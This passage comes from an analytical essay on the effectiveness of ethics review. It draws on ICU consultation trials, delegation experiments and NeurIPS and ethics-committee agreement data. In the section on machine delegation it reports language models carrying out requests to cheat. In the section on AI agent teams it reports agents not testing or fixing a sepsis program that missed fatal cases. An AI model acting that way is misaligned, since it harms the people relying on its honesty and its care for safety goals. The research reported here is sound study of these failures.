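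*Outcomes of Ethics Consultations in Adult ICUs* (Au, Couillard and colleagues, 2018) was more positive. It accepted weaker study designs and so included 16 studies. Consultation was associated with 4.65 fewer ICU days and about four times the odds of agreement, but the confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 1.01 to 16.55, so the true effect on agreement could be negligible or very large. Selena Au, an intensive care doctor in Calgary, later told Relias Media that the evidence shows a possible benefit and little sign of harm.

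It is unclear whether the deaths in these trials indicate harm from consultation. The consultation group did not have the lower death rate in any trial. Schildmann and colleagues pooled all four trials and found a risk of death 10 percent higher with consultation, with a confidence interval from 1 percent lower to 23 percent higher. The difference could be due to chance. Consultants may also have helped families stop treatment that the patient would not have wanted, which would be a success. Or some patients may have died who wanted to continue treatment and might have lived. The trials cannot distinguish these explanations because they did not record what each patient wanted.

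Newer reviews group ethics consultation with family meetings, information leaflets and other help with decisions. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of shared decision-making for critically ill patients*, combined 15 randomised trials with 3,678 patients, including the 2003 trial and the San Francisco one. With such help, ICU stays were slightly shorter among patients who died, by 0.15 standard deviations, but not among patients overall. Relatives were no less depressed or anxious, and the review found no improvement in decisions or communication.

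### Counting only the patients who died

If consultation spares dying patients some treatment, one would expect an effect only among patients who die. Such an effect can also be a statistical artefact. Randomisation makes the two groups alike at the start, when nobody knows who will die. If consultation affects who dies, the patients who died in the two groups are no longer comparable.

The average hospital stay among patients who die can fall even if ethics consultation does not shorten treatment for those who would have died anyway. For example, under usual care, one of two patients might die on day 12 while the other goes home. With a consultant, the first would still die on day 12, but the second patient's family might agree to stop treatment, and that patient would die on day 2. The average stay among patients who died would then fall from 12 days to 7.

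In the 2003 trial, 173 of the 276 patients in the consultation group died, compared with about 160 expected at the usual-care death rate. If the 13 extra patients had died immediately and the consultations had affected nobody else, the average hospital stay among patients who died would have fallen by about 0.9 days, less than a third of the reduction that the trial found. By the same rough calculation, the extra deaths could account for about two-fifths of the reduction in ICU days.

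This alone probably does not explain the result. But 13 is only the net difference, and consultants could have changed the outcome for more than 13 patients, some in each direction. For instance, a patient who moved to a hospice after a long stay and died there would count as having survived to discharge. Moving such patients out of the group that died would shorten that group's average stay without shortening anyone's treatment.

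Statisticians call this problem truncation by death. *Prioritizing attributes of approaches to analyzing patient-centered outcomes* describes ways to handle it, such as combining death and length of stay in a single outcome. The same pattern appears in *Association of Surrogate Decision-making Interventions for Critically Ill Adults*, a 2019 review of ways to support relatives who decide for ICU patients. With these interventions, ICU stays were 2.1 days shorter among patients who died but only 0.8 days shorter among all patients, and the confidence interval for all patients included no effect.

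### Is less treatment more ethical?

Even a perfectly measured fall in days of treatment would not show that the decisions had become more ethical. Bell and colleagues report that Schneiderman called treatment "nonbeneficial" if the patient never left hospital, because it had failed to achieve a fundamental goal of medicine. But doctors learn only afterwards whether a patient will leave. In the 2003 trial, 42 percent of the patients in usual care left hospital alive, although all of them had entered the trial because of a dispute over treatment. A week on a ventilator could be an equally reasonable choice for two patients and count as nonbeneficial only for the one who died in hospital.

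Schildmann and colleagues also object to the label because some patients want every available treatment, or want to live until a relative arrives, and days spent that way follow their wishes. Another problem is that the measure counts only a reduction in days as success. Bell's review describes a study in which, when consultants changed doctors' plans, they usually persuaded them to withhold life support, but in seven consultations they persuaded them to give life support they had not planned to use. A researcher counting days would score those seven as failures.

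An ethicist quoted in *Ethics Consult Requestors Validate Value of Ethicists, Voice Concerns About Access* points out that a shorter stay may be right for the patient but also saves the hospital money, and warns against making shorter stays a target. Researchers still measure length of stay, however. *The Effect of Proactive Clinical Ethics Consultations on End-of-life Care* is Kaohsiung Medical University's registration of another Taiwanese trial, with 224 planned patients. The trial's main outcomes are length of stay and time on life-sustaining treatment.

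A better trial would record what patients wanted, from an advance directive or from people who knew them, and check whether their treatment matched it. Schildmann's group recommends a similar approach. This would be harder than counting days, and some patients have left no clear wishes.

### Training the doctors instead

An alternative to delegating ethical decisions is to improve the judgment of the people who make them. In *Coaching doctors to improve ethical decision-making in adult hospitalized patients*, Benoit, De Pauw and colleagues (2024) tested this approach in ten departments of Ghent University Hospital in Belgium. Psychologists coached the doctors for four months on leading team discussions and recognising the emotions behind their decisions. The departments started in random order, and those still waiting served as the comparison.

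Among the 6,614 patients in the broad analysis, doctors wrote orders against resuscitation and intubation for 3.4 percent with coaching and 1.9 percent without. Deaths within a year were about equal. Like days of treatment, such orders are a doubtful measure because more of them is not always better. Staff questionnaires showed no change in the ethical climate. The trial did not compare coaching with consultation, so it does not show which works better.

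Doctors and nurses in the trial could anonymously flag any patient who they thought was receiving too much treatment, and a patient counted once two of them had done so. The researchers needed 605 such patients but got only 125 out of 7,254 admitted. Asked why, 75 percent of nurses said that attention to the study had faded, 44 percent mentioned fear of blaming doctors, and 43 percent doubted that a flag would change anything. *Ethicists Can Counter Clinicians’ Perceptions of Consults as Unhelpful* (Kusterbeck, 2025) reports on interviews with 113 clinicians, some of whom avoid ethics committees because they find them unhelpful. If hospital staff rarely flag patients they see every day, a conference should not assume that a busy reviewer will flag every worrying paper.

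### From the bedside to a research paper

The trials that found an effect all began with a known dispute, so they apply best to a flagged paper whose authors and reviewers already disagree about something specific, such as whether to release a dataset. Even in that case, several differences between hospitals and machine learning research suggest that the advice would have less effect.

A hospital ethics consultant advises during a patient's treatment, when the doctor can still act on the advice, whereas a conference reviewer comments on finished work. The hospital trials are closer in timing to advice from an IRB, a company committee that meets before the project starts, or reviewers who comment before funding.

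The consultant can also ask the family what the patient would have wanted. An ethics reviewer cannot meet with the two million people in the invented face dataset, most of whom do not know that they are in it. A measure like Chen's would be almost useless here, because the authors and the reviewer could quickly agree to add a paragraph on privacy without learning whether the people in the photographs accept the risk.

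Hospitals and research teams also differ in how much money and effort they save by following ethics advice. Stopping treatment with a family's agreement frees a bed and ends a difficult week for the staff, so the hospital has little reason to resist. The face team would gain nothing comparable by deleting the photographs. Even a large effect in the ICU would therefore be a poor guide to how often researchers follow advice that goes against their interests.

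The main limitation of the four consultation trials for the question of delegation is that none could have detected diffusion of responsibility. They randomised individual patients inside hospitals where every doctor knew that a consultant was available. If that knowledge made doctors think less about ethics, it would have affected patients in both groups, so comparing the groups would not reveal it. In the terms of the earlier model, such a trial can estimate what the reviewer adds but not how much care the author gives up. Measuring that would require randomising whole hospitals or departments to have a consultation service or not, as Benoit's team did with coaching, and observing how doctors handle the cases they never refer.

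## Experiments on delegation and responsibility

Hospital trials could not detect whether people take less care when someone else shares a decision. Laboratory experiments are better suited to this because researchers can give everyone the same moral choice and vary only who else takes part. The stakes are usually a few dollars or euros, and the participants are mostly students or paid online volunteers.

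### Letting someone else be selfish

In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money with a recipient who has no say. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, ran three experiments in which some players repeatedly decided how much to share, while others hired agents to decide for them. Recipients received significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. Players tended to hire the agents who gave away the least, so they could keep the money without deciding themselves to give the recipient nothing. A company that picks its own review committee has a similar opportunity, but conference authors do not, because they cannot choose their ethics reviewers.

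Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, studied whom the losers of an unfair split hold responsible. They put 920 students in Zurich into groups of four. Player A could give everyone 5 points, or give 9 points each to A and player B and 1 point each to the other two. In some versions, A could hand the choice to B, who gained as much as A from the unfair split. In some versions, one of the two losers could then give up a point to take away up to seven points from the others.

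A players who chose the unfair split themselves lost 4.27 points on average as punishment. If A delegated and B chose the unfair split, A lost 1.31 points and B lost 3.96. Players seem to have anticipated this, since 56 percent of A players delegated when the losers could punish them and 17 percent did when nobody could. Delegation was also the most profitable choice.

When the losers could punish, groups ended up with the unfair split 39 percent of the time if A could delegate and 38 percent if A could not. Without punishment, the figures were 80 and 65 percent, but each version had only about 35 decisions, so the difference could be chance. By the criteria used for judging review, delegation clearly changed responsibility, but its effect on harm is uncertain.

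People could shift blame onto something that had no intentions. In one version, A could delegate to a computerised die with a 40 percent chance of choosing the unfair split. If it did, A lost 2.98 points, compared with 4.64 when A chose that split directly. Bartling and Fischbacher also describe an experiment by Lucas Coffman, published in 2011, in which a dictator could take money from an intermediary, leaving the intermediary nothing to share. Observers punished this less than keeping the money directly. Researchers might likewise escape some blame by pointing to a review that had little chance of changing anything. The reviewer may still be blamed, since Garofalo and Rott found in *Shifting Blame* that recipients of an unfair decision punished both the person who made it and the spokesperson who announced it.

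### When one person's choice seems not to matter

In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020) offered 252 people in Bonn €10 to let a healthy mouse die. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise all have been killed, but participants learned this only afterwards. Of those who decided alone about one mouse, 46.0 percent took the money. Others decided in groups of eight, without knowing the others' choices, and all eight mice died if at least one member took the money. Of the participants in groups, 58.6 percent took it, and the mice died in every group.

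The researchers explain the increase with a short calculation. In it, €10 is worth 1, *c* is how much the deaths would trouble a person, and *p* is the chance, in that person's view, that nobody else in the group will take the money. Taking the money yields 1 − *c*, because the mice certainly die. Refusing yields −(1 − *p*)*c* on average, because the mice still die if anyone else takes it. Taking the money is therefore better when *c* is below 1/*p*. A person who puts *p* at 10 percent would refuse only if the deaths troubled them more than ten times as much as losing €10. Consistent with this, participants who thought their own choice more likely to matter were less likely to take the money. The researchers estimate that about 14 percent refused regardless of what they believed about the others.

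Every mouse in the groups' care died, but nearly all of them would have died even if grouping had made nobody less scrupulous, because one person could cause all the harm. If 54 percent of people refuse when alone, the chance that eight such people all refuse is 0.54 to the eighth power, or 0.7 percent. The change in behaviour is the 12.6-point difference between individuals deciding in groups and those deciding alone.

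Falk and colleagues repeated the test with 481 people who could keep €10 or have the researchers give €15 to a charity for children with cancer. Of those deciding alone, 39.7 percent kept the money. In groups where one selfish choice cancelled the whole donation, 58.3 percent kept it, and when those groups played again the share rose by another 12.5 percentage points. In another version, people chose in turn, knowing the earlier choices, and 72.1 percent kept the money. Once someone had cancelled the donation, nearly everyone after them took the €10.

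Researchers can reason this way too. A team might say that if it did not scrape the two million faces, another team would. A conference reviewer who sees that the photographs are already online is in the position of a late player, although the reviewer can still limit further harm. Flagging a paper is different because one flag is enough. Silent reviewers therefore cannot claim that one objection would achieve nothing, but they can assume that somebody else will object. This is closer to the bystander experiments, in which researchers stage an emergency and one helper is enough. The rise in selfish choices in Bonn is not an estimate of how often reviewers fail to flag papers.

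### Vague instructions to a machine

Delegating to a machine can also make people less honest. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) ran 13 experiments, most of which used a simple test of cheating. People saw ten rolls of a die and reported the numbers, earning one US cent per point reported. In the first experiment, with 597 people, 95 percent of those who reported for themselves were honest. The others used one of three ways to tell a simple program how to report for them.

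About 75 percent of participants were honest when they had to write an explicit rule for each number. This fell to about 50 percent when they chose example data to train the program, and to about 15 percent when they set a dial running from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". A second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, gave similar results. The 15 percent figure is partly due to the scoring, because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest and moving it even one notch towards profit counted as cheating. But the main differences remained when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead.

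The dial let people obtain false reports without asking for them outright. Authors who must say only whether they have "considered ethical issues" can be similarly vague. If they had to state on a form whose photographs the team used, and which of those people agreed, their answers would be either true or false. This might make authors more careful, but that is only a guess, since Köbis and colleagues studied people giving instructions, not filling in forms.

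In later experiments, people wrote instructions in ordinary language for another person or for a language model. In the die task, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and there was no clear sign that they asked more of machines than of humans. Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 percent of the requests to cheat as much as possible, even though obeying paid better. The language models carried out about 60 percent of these requests in a tax-reporting task and 95 percent in the die task. The four models, all now old, obeyed less often when the instructions ended with an explicit ban on cheating.

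The refusals show that a person in the middle can act as a check. Hamman's players got around this check by choosing their agents, and people also preferred dishonest agents when Köbis and colleagues let them choose based on past reports. Delegation does not always have bad effects. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that it increased prosocial behavior in a game where a group must together contribute enough money to avoid a loss.

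### Expecting to explain a decision

In these experiments, people either let someone else make the choice or shared it with a group in which one vote hardly mattered. Ethics review usually leaves the choices with the researchers and adds an independent check. The experiments show that people will use others to avoid blame, but they cannot show that people take less care because someone else will check their work. The instructions also spelled out the harm, so no one had to search for an ethical problem. The experiments therefore cannot provide evidence for the loss of care that the earlier model of authors and reviewers depends on.

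Research on accountability is closer to ethics review, because people make their own decision and expect to justify it to someone. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed this literature and found that accountability can reduce biases in judgment, leave them unchanged or make them worse. People think harder and more self-critically under fairly narrow conditions. Before they form an opinion, they must learn that they will have to explain themselves, and they must not know what the audience wants to hear. The audience must be well informed, care about accuracy and judge how people reached the decision rather than how it turned out. People must also accept that the audience has a right to ask.

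People who know their audience's opinion can adopt it instead of thinking the question through, and people who have already decided tend to look for arguments to defend their decision. *Do the Right Thing* tested staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability did not always lead them to emphasise the most accurate information, and could make them favour information that the people they answered to would find acceptable.

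By these standards, the IRB's early timing is an advantage. By the time a conference asks its questions, the face paper's team has every reason to defend the dataset. The team may also know from published guidelines what reviewers like to read. Secret standards would be unfair, but a conference could publish its standards and still ask open questions, such as what other data the team considered and why it rejected them. Ethics reviewers would need enough technical knowledge to recognise a poor answer. Conferences could also send authors the questions a year before the deadline, which would take little effort and might meet the condition about timing.

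*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews experiments on the benefits of judging people by how they decide, and points out blind spots in that research. In ethics review, authors may learn which explanations satisfy reviewers and repeat them. Asking a team how it reached a decision can improve the decision, but a conference that only counts completed answers will not know whether it did.

### Teams of AI agents

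Researchers can repeat an experiment on a whole project team many times by using AI agents, which are language models that use tools and work through a task on their own. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu et al., 2026) compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 tasks. The teams were better at achieving business goals but kept less well to the ethical standards their developers intended. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) looked for the reason and for remedies, using five of Anthropic's Claude models.

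In their main task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told to make the program catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Treating 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the first goal, at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents had to choose which goal to give up, knowing that a missed case was fatal.

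The researchers compared a single agent that wrote a whole program with a team of a manager and eight coders, who each wrote one part and could not message the others. They ran each arrangement about 30 times per model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents'. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only 5 and 1 with the other two models. In a second task, writing a program to recommend news articles, teams scored 3 to 17 points lower at keeping out misinformation, and Mythos Preview had the smallest gap.

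The researchers had another model read the agents' transcripts. In the sepsis task, teams less often tested the finished program on real data and less often discovered that it was missing patients. When they did discover this, they less often tried to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 percent of the average gap. In the news task they accounted for only 16 percent, which was not statistically significant. The researchers randomly assigned the arrangements but not the behaviours, so neither percentage proves that the behaviours caused the gap. The model reading the transcripts also knew how each run had ended, which may have influenced its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation.

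The researchers call this diffusion of responsibility. It is partly obedience, since the manager told each coder to write one part. Human projects divide work in the same way. If one student collects images of faces, another trains the model and a third writes the paper, each can do their job well while nobody asks whether the dataset should exist.

The table gives the average gain over an ordinary team across the five models, in percentage points. The sepsis score is the share of cases caught, and the news score is the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

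| Arrangement | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |

Combining a lead with a specification was the most reliable remedy. The lead alone worked well on sepsis with three of the models and unevenly with the other two. Its gain on news was too small to distinguish from chance. The specification alone helped modestly and inconsistently. The group chat helped some models, but its average gain on sepsis was not statistically significant.

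Review of the coders' work is the closest parallel to ethics review, and it did not reliably help in either task. The researchers tried giving each coder a separate reviewer, having coders review each other and having the manager review everything. Telling reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system and to ask for changes was no more reliable. In the sepsis task, neither telling all the coders that they were personally responsible for safety nor requiring them to report concerns to the manager closed the gap. The reporting rule is much like an ethics flag, and telling all the coders they were responsible resembles the NeurIPS statement that ethical research is a shared responsibility.

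The safety lead had more power than any conference reviewer. It was one of the eight coders, was responsible for making sure the finished program met the safety goal, and could change any file. It could therefore see the whole system, knew it was responsible for the problem, and could fix it, much as Thompson recommends for overseers in government. But an agent that writes part of the program is not a delegated reviewer, so the sepsis result is better evidence for naming a responsible person inside the research team than for adding one outside it. In a third task, writing proposals for consulting clients, some with unethical requests, the researchers put an ethics lead outside the usual chain of command but gave it power over the team. With Opus 4.1, teams with this lead scored higher on ethics than a single agent.

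With agents, researchers could run the same team 30 times, change one rule and read everything its members wrote, which no one could do with a human research group. The experiments suggest that a team can neglect a risk that each member would have dealt with alone, even when no member is lazy or afraid of blame. They cannot show how often human teams do this. Agents do not lose a publication by raising a problem or resent a colleague who raises one. Each team's members were copies of the same model, so a reviewer probably shared many of the coder's blind spots. A human ethicist reading an engineer's paper might do better. The instructions also stated the safety goal from the start, whereas the reviewer of the face paper would first have to notice that there was a risk.

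## Whether two reviewers flag the same risks

*A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, by Bengio, Raji and colleagues, reports that 97 percent of the papers flagged for ethical risks that year were flagged by only one reviewer. Unless other reviewers would have flagged the same papers, a conference may miss a risk simply because of who was assigned to review the paper.

Agreement does not show that reviewers are right, since two people can miss the same risk. But when two reviewers give opposite answers to a question that has a right answer, one of them is wrong. So if pairs of reviewers disagree on 20 percent of papers, the average reviewer must be wrong on at least 10 percent.

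### The NeurIPS duplicate-review experiment

In 2021 the NeurIPS program chairs chose 10 percent of submissions at random and had two committees review each one (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). Each committee had its own reviewers and area chair, and none of them knew that a second copy of the paper existed. The program chairs mainly wanted to know how often committees disagreed about accepting a paper, but the review form also required every reviewer to say whether the paper needed ethics review. The analysis covers the 882 duplicated papers still under consideration when authors received their first reviews.

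| | Second committee flagged | Second committee did not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First committee flagged | 3 | 20 | 23 |
| First committee did not flag | 19 | 840 | 859 |
| Total | 22 | 860 | 882 |

If the committees had flagged papers at random, they would have shared about 23 × 22 / 882 = 0.6 flags. They would have shared three or more only about 2 percent of the time, so they were probably responding to something in the papers. But the committees flagged 42 different papers between them, and both flagged only three of these (7 percent). When one committee flagged a paper, the other also flagged it about 13 percent of the time.

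Committees also disagreed about quality, and one rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. They agreed even less on which papers should get talks and other special slots, which went to about 3 percent of papers. One set of committees picked 29 papers, the other picked 25, and they agreed on 3. Ethics flags were therefore about as inconsistent as the choice of the best papers, and some of the inconsistency probably comes from picking a few papers out of hundreds. Inconsistency matters more for ethics, because catching one risky paper does not make up for missing another, while a conference loses little by honouring one excellent paper instead of another.

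Flagging still depends on individual reviewers. The 2026 ICML form, reproduced in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, makes the ethics question optional, whereas NeurIPS required every reviewer to answer it in 2021.

### Estimating how many papers both committees missed

Ecologists use a method called *capture-recapture* to estimate the size of an animal population, including the animals they have not seen. Suppose someone catches 100 fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. A week later they catch 50 fish, and 10 have marks. Since a fifth of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a fifth of the fish in the lake, which gives an estimate of 500. In general, the estimate is the size of the first catch times the size of the second, divided by the number caught both times.

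The same reasoning works for papers, with a flag counting as a catch. The estimate is 23 × 22 / 3, or about 169 papers that some committee would flag. This formula tends to overestimate when few animals are caught twice, so statisticians often use a correction by Douglas Chapman. It adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result, giving 24 × 23 / 4 − 1 = 137. Since the two committees flagged 42 papers between them, both would have missed roughly 95 to 127 more.

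These numbers are very rough because they depend so heavily on three papers. With two shared flags, the simple formula would give 253 papers, and with four it would give 127.

False flags also push the estimate up. Some reviewers flagged papers because the authors had presented the results poorly, and a second committee has no reason to repeat that mistake. In about 35 percent of the flagged papers that received two ethics reviews that year, neither ethics reviewer saw a problem. If the same share of flags in the experiment were false, and all three papers flagged by both committees had real problems, one committee would have found about 15 papers with real problems and the other about 14. The simple formula then gives about 71 papers instead of 169.

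Another error could make the estimate too low. The method assumes that every risky paper is equally easy to flag, but a paper on police surveillance is much easier to flag than one with a badly chosen error weight. If both committees caught mainly the obvious cases, their overlap would be larger than the method assumes. The estimate also leaves out risks that no committee would recognise.

Even if only 71 papers had real problems, each committee found only about a fifth of them. In the earlier model of authors and reviewers, technical reviewers flagged 40 percent of the papers whose authors missed a risk, a figure chosen for illustration. If they flagged 20 percent instead, and ethics reviewers still recognised three-quarters of the problems they saw, review would catch 15 percent of the risks that authors miss. If authors would catch 60 percent of risks without review, review would then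 do net harm if it lowered their rate below about 53 percent. The threshold in the original example was 43 percent.

The chairs also had direct evidence that reviewers missed risks. Late in the process, they searched the submissions for certain keywords and found papers that no reviewer had flagged. Some used datasets that their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons, and others were about generating faces or voices.

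### Agreement between ethics reviewers

NeurIPS tried to get two ethics reviews of each flagged paper, and 202 papers received both. Bengio and colleagues report that in 61 percent of these papers, at least one ethics reviewer saw no ethical issue. In 42 percent of those, the other reviewer did see one. The two reviewers therefore disagreed about whether there was an issue in about a quarter of the 202 papers.

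| Ethics reviewers' verdicts | Calculation | Share of the 202 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Both saw an issue | 1 − 0.61 | 39% |
| Neither saw an issue | 0.61 × 0.58 | 35% |
| They disagreed | 0.61 × 0.42 | 26% |

The two reviewers therefore agreed on about 74 percent of papers. Some of that agreement would have happened by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

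The average reviewer saw an issue in about 52 percent of papers (the 39 percent where both did, plus half of the 26 percent where they disagreed). Two people answering at random at that rate would agree on 0.52² + 0.48², or about 50 percent of papers. Kappa is therefore (0.744 − 0.501) / (1 − 0.501), or about 0.49. This counts as moderate on a common scale by Landis and Koch, which *Measuring the State of Open Science in Transportation Using Large Language Models* (2026) sets out. It is not unusually low for moral questions. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), two people who classified moral verdicts reached a kappa of 0.59.

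The same calculation gives a kappa of 0.11 for the original flags. The committees made the same choice on 96 percent of papers, but because flags are so rare, committees that flagged at random would have agreed on 95 percent. Kappa can be low despite high agreement when one answer is very common. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment* reports a case in which two raters agreed on 98 of 100 items and still had a kappa of zero, because one of them had answered yes every time. The gap between 0.49 and 0.11 therefore exaggerates how much better the ethics reviewers did. But the low kappa for the original flags is consistent with the more direct finding that a second committee repeated only 13 percent of them.

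The ethics reviewers had an easier task because someone had already told them there might be a problem. They also took part in the same discussion of the paper, so some may have seen the other's opinion before settling on their own. Noticing a possible risk seems less reliable than judging one that someone else has flagged.

If each paper either had an ethical issue or did not, a 26 percent disagreement rate means that the average ethics reviewer was wrong on at least 13 percent of papers. Language models also disagree with one another. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used panels of three language models to judge automated reviews of scientific papers. The models' votes correlated at 0.90 or more when they only had to say whether a review had found an error that researchers had planted, but at 0.32 to 0.58 when they had to decide whether some other criticism was valid. The criticisms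 concerned science in general, not ethics, but the result suggests that replacing people with models would not by itself make ethics judgments consistent.

Ethics reviewers also had to say whether the authors had acknowledged the issue. In 82 percent of papers, at least one reviewer said they had not, and in 43 percent of those the other reviewer said they had done so adequately, so the two disagreed on about 35 percent of papers. But only 65 percent of papers had a reviewer who saw any issue, so in at least 17 percent, someone must have said that the authors failed to acknowledge an issue that neither reviewer thought existed. The form's wording probably confused reviewers, and a clearer question might have produced better agreement.

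### One protocol, several boards

IRBs might agree with one another more than conference reviewers do, because they have more time and discuss each study as a group. Studies of Britain's research ethics committees have tested agreement by giving several committees the same application.

Angell, Sutton and colleagues, in *Consistency in Research Ethics Committee decision-making*, compared three committees in one English health region in 2004 and 2005. An administrator chose 18 applications and sent each to all three. One committee's letter went to the applicant, and the other two reviewed a copy that the administrator mixed in with their usual work. The committees made the same decision on 11 applications and disagreed on 7. Kappa was 0.29, with a confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.73, so true agreement could be anywhere from no better than chance to quite good.

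Six applications were refused by at least one committee, but only one was refused by all three. One committee refused five and the others refused two each, so part of the disagreement came from one committee being stricter. In one case, one committee refused the application, another asked for changes and the third decided that it was outside its remit.

Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016), in *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*, show how committees can agree on most of a study and still reach opposite decisions. The proposed trial would compare stopping and continuing milk feeds when premature babies had blood transfusions. Hospitals already did both, and babies would take part unless their parents opted out. The researchers sent identical applications to 12 committees, whose members did not know about the others.

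Of the twelve ethics committees that reviewed the same trial, nine approved it and three refused, so two of them chosen at random would have reached different decisions 41 percent of the time. No committee objected to collecting data from electronic patient records, and ten objected to a sentence suggesting that babies might be safer in the trial than outside it. The committees disagreed about opt-out consent. One that refused the trial called opt-out consent "recruitment without consent". Another first required parents to opt in, but accepted opt-out consent after the researchers sent more evidence. The researchers, Gale and colleagues, had defended opt-out consent to the committees, so they were not neutral about which decisions were right.

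Committees can also make the same decision for different reasons. Trace and Kolstoe (2017), in *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, analysed the minutes of 15 committees that had reviewed a trial of Chinese herbal medicine for recurrent urinary infections. Nine committees asked for changes or more information, and six refused the trial. The committees raised 130 different points, but only eight of these came up in more than half of the committees. In a similar exercise on a box for babies to sleep in beside their parents, 20 committees raised 87 points, 14 of which came up in at least half of the committees.

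Many of these points were minor, such as the wording of information sheets, so the totals exaggerate how many serious risks each committee missed. But some were important. Ten of the 15 committees commented on the danger that infections might get worse or on how the researchers would detect side effects. The other five did not, though they may have considered the danger and been satisfied without recording it. The committees also knew this was an exercise, and they could not question the researchers, whose answers might have settled some concerns.

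These committees can have up to 18 members and spend about 40 minutes on each study. A conference reviewer usually works alone and mostly reads for technical quality. If the committees cannot agree on which problems to raise, lone reviewers are unlikely to agree either. Conference reviewers may have an easier task, though, because they only have to notice that something deserves a closer look, while a committee has to weigh everything and reach a decision. Whether IRB decisions protect people is a separate question that depends on what happens in the studies the boards approve.

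### When disagreement is reasonable

One might reply that reviewers should sometimes disagree because reasonable people hold different moral views. *Should the decisions of institutional review boards be consistent?* (2019) compares ethics review with criminal sentencing. Strict rules make decisions in similar cases consistent, but prevent decision-makers from considering morally relevant facts that the rules don't cover. Discretion lets them consider those facts, but makes their decisions less consistent. The paper argues for discretion, with safeguards to limit the inconsistency.

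*Is 'inconsistency' in research ethics committee decision-making really a problem?* (2007) reached a similar view after examining the 54 letters the three English committees wrote about their 18 applications. The committees named different problems and asked for different remedies, but the paper warns against assuming this shows incompetence. Angell and colleagues likewise separate differences in moral judgment, which may be acceptable or even desirable, from carelessness and conflicts of interest, which are not.

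This is a good defence of the committees that split over opt-out consent, because they all knew what the researchers proposed and gave different weight to the parents' explicit agreement. It does little to excuse a reviewer who never noticed that a dataset contained people's faces.

Moral disagreement is a weaker explanation for differences in ethics flags than for differences in final decisions. A flag only asks someone else to look, so a reviewer who thinks reasonable people disagree about scraping photographs has a good reason to flag the paper, whatever their own view. A reviewer who thinks scraping is obviously acceptable may not flag it, so moral differences could explain some of the unmatched flags, but they probably do not explain most of them. Bengio and colleagues attribute the unmatched flags to uncertainty about which papers to flag, and the false flags for poor presentation support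 that explanation.

When two ethics reviewers disagree, conference organisers could find out why by showing each reviewer the other's comments and asking whether they had noticed the concern. If most reviewers had noticed it and thought it acceptable, the disagreements would be mainly moral, and more training would do little to remove them. If most had overlooked it, the conference should give reviewers better guidance and more time.

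Reasonable disagreement between reviewers can still be unfair to the people affected. In the hypothetical face project, whether anyone protects the two million people in the photographs could depend on which reviewer received the paper. Reviewers' discretion is easier to defend when they must explain their decisions and someone compares those explanations across cases.

### One reviewer or two

If a single committee finds 13 percent of the papers that some committee would flag, sending every paper to a second committee would raise that to about 25 percent. Reaching 90 percent would take about 17 committees, assuming each is equally likely to flag any of these papers. Duplicating 10 percent of submissions in 2021 increased the number of reviewers the organisers needed by about 10 percent, so full double review would require many more reviewers to find a few more risks.

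A keyword search takes much less work than human review and returns the same results every time. Bengio and colleagues recommend running one early, so that papers with common problems go to ethics review automatically. A search for withdrawn datasets or face generation would catch some papers that hurried reviewers overlook, but it would miss a paper that describes its data vaguely.

Assigning a second ethics reviewer only to papers that already have a flag takes much less reviewing time, since few papers are involved. Its effect depends on how the conference handles disagreement. With the 2021 figures, a single reviewer would see an issue in about 52 percent of flagged papers. The conference would act on 65 percent if it needed only one of two reviewers to see an issue, and on 39 percent if it needed both. Acting on either opinion misses fewer risks but burdens more authors whose work is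 fine. The conference has to decide which error is worse, as the hospital did when it chose a threshold for its cancer classifier. Since the conference's ethics reviewers can only advise, acting might mean asking the authors for an explanation, and in that case it makes sense to act on either opinion.

The extra work of duplicate review also matters for IRBs. *Ethics review of multi-centre trials in India* found that only 21 percent of the researchers and 31 percent of the ethics committee members surveyed wanted to keep separate reviews at every site of a trial. Using one committee saves time but hides disagreement, as Gale and colleagues point out about the British system. Sending a small random sample of applications to a second committee would keep the disagreement visible with little extra work.

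Inconsistent flagging also gives authors a second chance to avoid scrutiny. If the 2021 figure holds across conferences, a flagged paper resubmitted elsewhere without changes has about an 87 percent chance of not being flagged by the next committee. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* therefore recommends that conferences require authors to disclose earlier flags when they resubmit. The new reviewers might still decide the concern was mistaken, but they would not have to notice it themselves.

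## What conference records and author checklists show

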